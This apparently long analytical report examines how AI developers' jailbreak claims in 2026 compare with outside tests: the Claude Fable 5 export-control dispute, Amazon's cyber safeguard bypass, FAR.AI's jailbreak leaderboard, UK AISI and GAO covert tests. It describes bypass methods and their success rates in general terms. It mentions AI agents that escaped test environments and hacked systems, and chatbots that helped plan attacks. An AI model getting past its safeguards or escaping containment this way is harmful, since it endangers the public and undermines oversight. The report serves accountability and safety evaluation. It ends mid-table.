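On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed this. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

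The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which the companies' models hacked websites, not a dispute over published jailbreak results. But according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency asked for marketing materials and documents on incidents and safeguards. If those documents include unpublished jailbreak tests, FTC staff could compare them with what the companies advertised, which outsiders can rarely do. The subpoenas seek evidence and don't show that either company misled anyone.

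Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that week under consumer-protection laws. They accuse it of misleading users, including minors, about its chatbot's safety, according to Under30CEO's *FTC Investigation Targets OpenAI and Anthropic*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. These would also concern AI agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

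In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which penalises large developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model itself misbehaved, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording of its own framework ambiguous, but read it as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

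A company can also change its policy. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, many outsiders thought it had broken its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In May 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* had pointed out that the only penalty for breaking the policy was damage to the company's reputation. SB 53 has since added a fine for developers that break their current framework, but they can still rewrite it as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

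### Statements that mislead without being false

In a 2025 document, Anthropic described the most worrying universal jailbreaks as ones that extract detailed and accurate information "for the majority of questions within a domain". In its June 2026 statement, it described a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards and unblock "a wide range of cyber capabilities". If testers got a model to help with six out of ten kinds of cyberattack, that would be a majority, but experts could disagree in court about whether it was a wide range. A developer that had said "no universal jailbreak" could therefore defend the statement under the 2026 wording but would struggle to do so under the 2025 wording.

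Anthropic may have changed the wording for reasons other than avoiding liability. The 2025 description suits a list of questions about weapons, while cyberattacks involve many different tasks. Whatever the reason, a prosecutor has to show what a reasonable reader would have understood by "universal".

All the laws in the table except the EU's can apply to a public statement that is literally true but misleading, but enforcing them requires somebody to discover the missing fact and prove that it would have mattered to readers. The good-faith exception in SB 53 also gives a developer a defence if it used a definition that other testers use. That defence would be much weaker if internal messages showed that the company had chosen the definition after seeing the results.

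### When liability discourages disclosure

A developer can reduce its legal risk by saying less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits this by making large developers publish their risk assessments. The risk of silence is greater for what they publish voluntarily, such as interviews, research papers and the details outsiders need to judge a test that found no jailbreaks.

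Legal risk works like the publishing cost in Verrecchia's model. Suppose publishing an exact attack success rate carries a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit, at a cost of $550 million. The expected cost is $11 million, the amount that kept the company with a 10% rate from publishing in the earlier example. If a good-faith exception cuts that chance to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $2.75 million, and the company gains by publishing. Such an exception lets some careless statements go unpunished, but it can also encourage an honest developer to publish an unflattering number.

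## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government responded to a jailbreak by using export controls, which restrict what companies may sell or show to foreigners. Claude Fable 5 went offline the same day. The government didn't accuse anyone of making a misleading statement. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they have published little of the evidence that could settle the question.

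### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and said that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. That result rules out only discovery rates above about one per 330 hours. Anthropic also acknowledged that UK AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

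The system card gave more detail, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*. Bounty participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a specific, fairly simple task. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, mostly on simple tasks, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. UK AISI tested the version that went on sale and within a few hours had a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended this to some tasks in which the model acts over several steps, but it didn't get the model to complete a long attack.

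UK AISI cautioned that its testing was brief and that it had to adapt its methods, so these times don't measure how robust the safeguards were. Anthropic concluded in the card that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Still, a reader who saw only the bounty result would have missed UK AISI's results, which are the best reason to doubt that conclusion.

### Pliny the Liberator's claim

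Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but hadn't disabled the separate classifiers.

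Opus 4.8 plausibly wrote some of the answers, because it answers instead when Fable's classifiers block a request. But outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's logs. Pliny's reputation depends on successful jailbreaks, and Anthropic had a new product to protect.

Anthropic and Pliny were also using the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic counted only attacks that got past its core safeguards and gave meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But refusal training is a safeguard too, so Pliny may have jailbroken Fable 5 in the usual sense without showing that it was dangerous.

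### Amazon's warning and the export controls

Amazon's researchers, who were also testing Fable 5 that week, found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models.

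The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about what followed. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that an official told Politico the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

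That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred it from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) states that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. But according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. Both reports could be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence that the models had created it.

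Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official told Axios that when Amodei realised the letter would have this effect, Lutnick told him that was the goal. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

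### The talks and the return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, said Anthropic's changes weren't good enough, and the company made more.

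On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, and staff and computing power to help with the work.

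### What each side stood to gain or lose

Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to call the jailbreak minor. Its own warnings made that harder. It had described models like Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and Amodei had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death", as The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* recalls. Officials who believed these warnings had good reason to worry when they heard that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards.

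Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had named the company a "supply-chain risk", which stops contractors from using its AI in their military work. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

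Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motive for the export controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* reports pushback against the idea that the Pentagon dispute motivated the controls.

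The administration had other reasons to be strict. It had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, Fox Business reports, and officials complained that the company had released it without waiting for the new vetting process. Officials also had an interest in the jailbreak being serious enough to justify shutting down a major product, and later in the repair being good enough to justify its return. But hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the government's actions, because in the same month it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

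Amazon had interests on both sides. It invests in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose money if they went offline. It also competes with Anthropic and has cloud customers to protect from hackers. Jassy's warning is somewhat more credible because it could hurt Amazon's investment, although he may not have expected the government to react so strongly. He was also concerned about every company's models, which makes it less likely that he was trying to damage one rival. Amazon hasn't explained its motives. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

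### What Katie Moussouris could see

Amazon doesn't appear to have published its report. The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, and she says she was unpaid.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass".

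Moussouris's account is good evidence of what the report contained. It is specific enough that Amazon could contradict it if it were wrong, and it broadly matches Anthropic's later description. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she took some risk in criticising the department. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration responded by calling her a "radical Democrat", but that doesn't show that she got anything wrong.

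But Anthropic chose who would see the report, and it may have expected her to be sympathetic. It hasn't said whether it showed the report to anyone who reached a different conclusion.

Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, but Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also said he had reviewed the research. He found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that justified the government's reaction, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*. Stamos organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Moussouris noted that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report when they signed. They could judge from experience what other models can do, but their signatures are almost no evidence about what Amazon found. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by the hacker group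 AI Village, based its description of the jailbreak on Anthropic's statement. Much of the apparent agreement among experts therefore depends on one or two readers and Anthropic.

Moussouris's account can't show whether the government had evidence beyond Amazon's report, or whether the technique would have worked on more dangerous tasks. It also can't settle whether this was a jailbreak, because that depends on what Anthropic meant its safeguards to block. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). This doesn't contradict her blog post if she meant that they tried and got only harmless help. But Anthropic itself later called the technique a minor bypass.

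### Whether the bypass was narrow

Anthropic said on 12 June that the bypass was narrow. If so, its safeguards had mostly held and the government had overreacted. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had seen the technique find "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

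The exploit code matters because Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and intends the classifiers to block it. The list it published after Fable 5's return also classes fixing known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. Anthropic was therefore fairly willing to allow most of the help Amazon obtained, but the exploit code seems to be in a category it meant to block. Anthropic described everything Amazon obtained as routine defensive work. Security teams do write such code to confirm that a flaw is real, but Fortune (2026) points out that the process could also help attackers.

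Anthropic may have left the exploit code out of its first statement because it was writing in a hurry. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, but by then it had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, so its early account could have been more complete.

Nobody has published evidence that the technique worked on a wide range of attacks, or a test showing that it was limited to one kind of task. To show that it was limited, Anthropic would have had to try the technique on other requests that the classifiers should block, such as writing malware, and report that it failed.

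In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi considers an argument for the government's side, that if a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, the problem is that it got out. He rejects the comparison in this case because he thinks the model was only doing what it was supposed to do, but he proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would take real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that weaker models couldn't. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable and Amazon's technique, and others would try with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the Fable user did better, the bypass would have provided uplift. No such test appears to be public.

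### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave Amazon nothing it couldn't get elsewhere. In Anthropic's own tests, models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

The claim is probably true. Anthropic named the models, and both Amazon and the government could have checked the claim on the code in the report. Stamos's assessment also supports it. But no independent party appears to have published a repeat of the test, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly without Amazon's code.

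Even if the comparison is true, it shows only that Amazon's tasks were easy. A test that every model passes can't reveal whether the bypass gave access to the much stronger abilities of Mythos. Harder tasks could have shown this quickly. In one system card test, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Twenty similar attempts would produce about 18 exploits on average if a bypass fully unlocked Mythos, and about two if it gave only the abilities of Opus 4.8.

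### What the NSA is said to have found

The government's most important claim comes from unnamed officials. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico's reporting, writes that a senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. Another official told Axios that the government ran its own tests. Fox Business went further, reporting in its account of officials' concerns that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

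The NSA could have verified Amazon's findings just by getting the same outputs from Fable 5, which Anthropic never denied was possible. Showing that the safeguards could be removed altogether would have required much more and would have contradicted Anthropic's account. The public reports don't make clear which of these the NSA did. The NSA doesn't appear to have published its methods or results, and the Fox Business report doesn't name the other five companies.

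The NSA has the expertise to test such a claim, but it isn't independent of the administration that imposed the controls. It may also have good reasons to keep details secret, but it could still say how many kinds of attack it tried and how many worked, which wouldn't help anyone repeat them. Until it does, outsiders can't confirm that anyone removed the safeguards.

The way the dispute ended is weak evidence against the broader claim. Anthropic's main announced fix was a classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. That would have been a small fix if officials believed that users could unlock everything Mythos can do, unless Anthropic also made wider changes that it didn't disclose. But the government didn't say that it had been wrong. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude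 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That could mean either that the models had become safer or that the government had learned they were safer than it thought.

### The new classifier and CAISI's verdict

Anthropic, which needed a convincing repair to get Fable 5 back on the market, said that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company didn't say how many attempts it had made or how much it had varied the wording, and no independent tester appears to have confirmed the figure. CAISI and the NSA presumably tested the repair, since they had rejected an earlier one, but their approval doesn't show whether they measured the same rate. The figure also covers only "the specific technique", so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop attackers who changed their approach.

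Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the problem would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier, meant to stop behaviour that the company said was never dangerous, also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published this verdict. Its researchers probably said something similar, because Anthropic would have risked a lot by inventing praise from an agency whose parent department could shut its models down again. But readers can't tell what CAISI tested, what it compared the safeguards with, or whether it added any reservations.

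CAISI had its own interests. It is part of the Commerce Department, which had to justify letting the model return. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the Financial Times reported that CAISI and the NSA would play a crucial role in setting standards for future models. A successful repair therefore made both agencies look useful.

According to the official's account in Axios, however, CAISI had told Anthropic during the talks that its changes weren't good enough. CAISI could have thought that the safeguards were very strong overall but still had a gap that Anthropic needed to close. If so, Anthropic's sentence was true but omitted CAISI's criticism.

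### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common way to rate jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its partners in drafting the scale include Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 jailbreak and is now helping to write the rules for judging future ones. The scale runs from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

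A tester scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is the jailbreak's uplift over existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The tester adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the developer may raise the provisional level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it. This stops a company from calculating a high score and then justifying a lower level.

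Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak used to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have received a severe rating. A jailbreak used to find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0 because ordinary security scanners already detect it, even though the model would have done the same thing in both cases.

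This is a sensible measure of danger to the public but a poor measure of how well safeguards work. A jailbreak can fall from critical to zero because other companies have released better models, even if the developer has done nothing to fix it.

The two accounts of Amazon's bypass would lead to very different ratings:

| Axis | If weaker models could do everything it unlocked | If it unlocked the full abilities of Mythos |
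|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so the result is CJS-0 | High |
| Breadth | Makes no difference | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Makes no difference | Unclear, because Amazon's method needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Makes no difference | High once the press had described the technique |

Nearly everything therefore depends on the comparison with other tools, which the developer may make itself. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help, because a developer can reach zero before the rule applies.

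Suppose the jailbroken model finds a flaw in nine out of ten attempts and a weaker model finds it in one out of ten. A developer could truthfully write that both models "can find" the flaw. With ten independent attempts, the weaker model would have about a 65% chance of finding it at least once. A hint about where to look, which a real attacker wouldn't have, could raise that chance further. The developer could then report zero uplift, even though the jailbreak would save an attacker a great deal of work. Anthropic's draft lowers the score for unreliable output from the jailbroken model, but for a fair comparison the tester also has to judge the weaker model's reliability in the same way, with the same code, instructions and number of attempts.

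The choice of tasks can also produce a zero. A jailbreak that worked on every kind of attack would get CJS-0 if the tester had tried it only on flaws that weaker models could find. A jailbreak should therefore get a zero only if the tester tried difficult tasks and found no gain.

Having the government or whoever reported the jailbreak make the comparison wouldn't remove the problem, because a rival could choose weak models for comparison, and an official could do the same to defend a ban. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government set up a formal process to collect jailbreak reports, assess their severity and decide how to respond. That would give companies more warning than they had in June, but outsiders could check the severity ratings only if the government published how it measured the baseline.

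### What testers have reported since

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it and that experts were still looking. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks. FAR.AI has also tested the model.

Outsiders have had trouble testing Fable 5 because another model sometimes answers for it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used Claude Code had to search separate logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. Most instead used Anthropic's API, which refused flagged requests unless they had turned on the switch to Opus. Some measured Fable alone, while others measured the whole product. A review described in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of the card's main results depended on private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the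 public can't use. It said such practices were common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google in some respects.

The safeguards became more important with the next version, Fable 5.1, whose cyber abilities match or exceed those of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. If Anthropic used the new scale, that statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated CJS-3 or lower.

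UK AISI didn't test Fable 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This was a loss because UK AISI had made progress against Fable 5 within hours. In 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* praised the two institutes for finding weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak that an automated system had developed from a weaker one. UK AISI can still test a model after release, but by then customers, and possibly attackers, are using it.

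## What outside tests have found and what outside testers have at stake

In June and July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI ran the same jailbreaks against Fable 5 and leading models from three other companies. The developers did not choose the attacks or the rule for judging them. Such tests are the most direct check on what developers publish about themselves, but outside testers also have interests and can make mistakes.

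### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The attacks were meant to get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber harm.

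Trying every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI started with eight requests per domain and kept only the attacks that succeeded on at least half. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
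|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, often still called xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Without jailbreaks, the models looked much more alike. FAR.AI gave each model the 360 requests in plain form, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any reply gave real help. Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15. Nearly half of the expert's attacks on Gemini were universal in at least one domain, but if Google had published only a test like this one, it could truthfully have reported that Gemini refused 99.7% of harmful requests.

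FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the classifier that followed Amazon's report, so the result can't show how the June version would have done. GPT-5.6 had been public only since 9 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, so jailbreakers had had little time to learn its weaknesses.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The two clean results are therefore good evidence of resistance to common public techniques, but much weaker evidence of resistance to a patient expert.

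### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing its spending on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and requests, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

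An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those FAR.AI found were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which corrected for near-duplicates and assumed an attacker who tests candidates one at a time, drops weak ones early and stops at the first reliable one. In the domains where random search had found something, the estimated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

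Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini by both methods, but the order of the domains depended on the method. Excluding biology, where FAR.AI found nothing, cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by simple division ($24) and its most expensive by the second method ($206). The ranking of these two models is therefore more reliable than any single price.

Dividing the money spent by the number of successful attacks doesn't work when there are none. FAR.AI instead used the same kind of reasoning that turns 3,000 hours without a find into an upper limit on the discovery rate. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, for example, the share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%. An upper limit on that share gives a lower limit on the cost of finding a working attack, which is $14,200 for somebody drawing from FAR.AI's collection. An attacker with a better idea could pay less. FAR.AI gives the same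 limit for Grok in biology, so the figure can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI's publicity overstated its results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The $58 figure is accurate, but it is the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Under the standard applied to developers, the claim about every domain is unsupported.

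### What FAR.AI counted as a jailbreak

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers. An answer counted only if the judge found that it was helpful and relevant and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist. To test the judge, five FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers. The judge's grades matched their labels on 89% of them. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

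FAR.AI therefore probably found more universal jailbreaks than it counted. If the judge misses harmful answers evenly, an attack that works on 90% of requests will score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of harmful answers, so even an attack that worked every time would score 67% on average.

This may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any model. Filters are another explanation, since they blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests on all four models. But FAR.AI counted ten biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3, so the judge probably missed fewer of the most explicit answers.

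The human check has a weakness. At first the judge seemed to miss 28.5% of harmful answers. The staff then rechecked only the 84 answers on which they and the judge had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. This could raise their agreement with the judge but not lower it.

The check also included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, none of which were successful jailbreaks according to the final labels. This suggests that successes were rare, but without any in the sample, the check couldn't measure how often the judge misses them for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Timm and colleagues write that judging errors don't affect the comparison between models, but their evidence on missed jailbreaks comes only from Gemini and Grok. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to explain a gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

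Google DeepMind correctly objected that jailbreaks differ in severity, which FAR.AI's count doesn't measure. FAR.AI's staff checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or made an attacker more capable, so detailed instructions that would never work could count as a successful jailbreak.

But the objection doesn't explain why the same attacks failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All the requests concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and outside specialists had reviewed half of them for potential harm. FAR.AI gave the affected companies unredacted transcripts, so Google could ask specialists to grade Gemini's answers and then publish how many were correct.

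### How long UK AISI needed

UK AISI needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model and seven hours, about 42 times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later.

How long a single search takes depends partly on luck. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak, and testers find universal jailbreaks in both at the same constant average rate. The chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then 1/(1 + *r*). For a 42-fold difference, this is about 2%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For a fivefold difference, it is 17%, so that result would be weak evidence that the second model is stronger without more searches.

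UK AISI's team presumably became better at finding jailbreaks in those six months, in which case the safeguards improved by more than the times suggest. Government testers can also have advantages that criminals lack. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the British government unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance, and models with no guardrails. A criminal without such help might need much longer than seven hours.

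UK AISI also made partial progress against Fable 5 in about two days, while FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak. The tests used different definitions and versions of the safeguards, but the contrast is what we would expect if testers get further by adapting their attacks than by running a fixed list.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests, so the results are better evidence about the models' training than about the products on sale.

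OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful projects, sometimes after little or no persuasion.

Both findings suited the company that published them. Each company's models also had an advantage on its own tests, because developers improve their models until they do well on those tests, and a rival's model hasn't had that preparation. Anthropic's conclusion that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models deserves more weight because it helped a competitor.

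In the exchange, each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models. That may have encouraged fairness, but it could also have made both companies more polite. Neither set of results can rule that out, though the companies did publish criticism that customers could use against either one.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Its investigators asked the chatbots for help planning simulated attacks, two with an explosive device and two on the electrical grid. The GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that safeguards intervened on every platform, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They obtained usable information from each chatbot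 in less than 12 hours and checked it through research, surveillance and expert interviews.

Because the tests were covert, the developers couldn't prepare for them, and the investigators faced the same safeguards as ordinary customers. Four successes show that someone could get past each chatbot's safeguards, but not how often this would work or which chatbot is weakest. The GAO assigned the scenarios at random and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which results. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

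*US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the GAO didn't always separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added. The objection is serious because the investigators used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. Some of the chatbots' answers also contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps. The experts' judgement that the plans were largely viable therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot wrote a viable plan alone.

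Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring a gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet the GAO wrote in its summary that the chatbots turned existing information into plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". It couldn't know how much time the chatbots saved without having people do the same task by other means.

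OpenAI also took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, replayed them on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. This is weak evidence of better safeguards, because the investigators had developed the requests against an older model and the test didn't adapt them to the new one.

The GAO withheld its prompts to prevent misuse. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results. Without that detail, the developers can't fully check the GAO's findings or fix the exact weaknesses it used.

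### Where self-reports and outside tests agree

The GAO's tests don't contradict the clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators tested older consumer versions, Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). They also needed to succeed in only one scenario per chatbot and could spend hours adapting their attacks, whereas FAR.AI looked for fixed attacks that worked on most requests.

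The developers' statements about the four leaderboard models compare with the outside results as follows. Google's and SpaceXAI's statements come from their responses to the GAO.

| Model | What the developer stated | What outsiders found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
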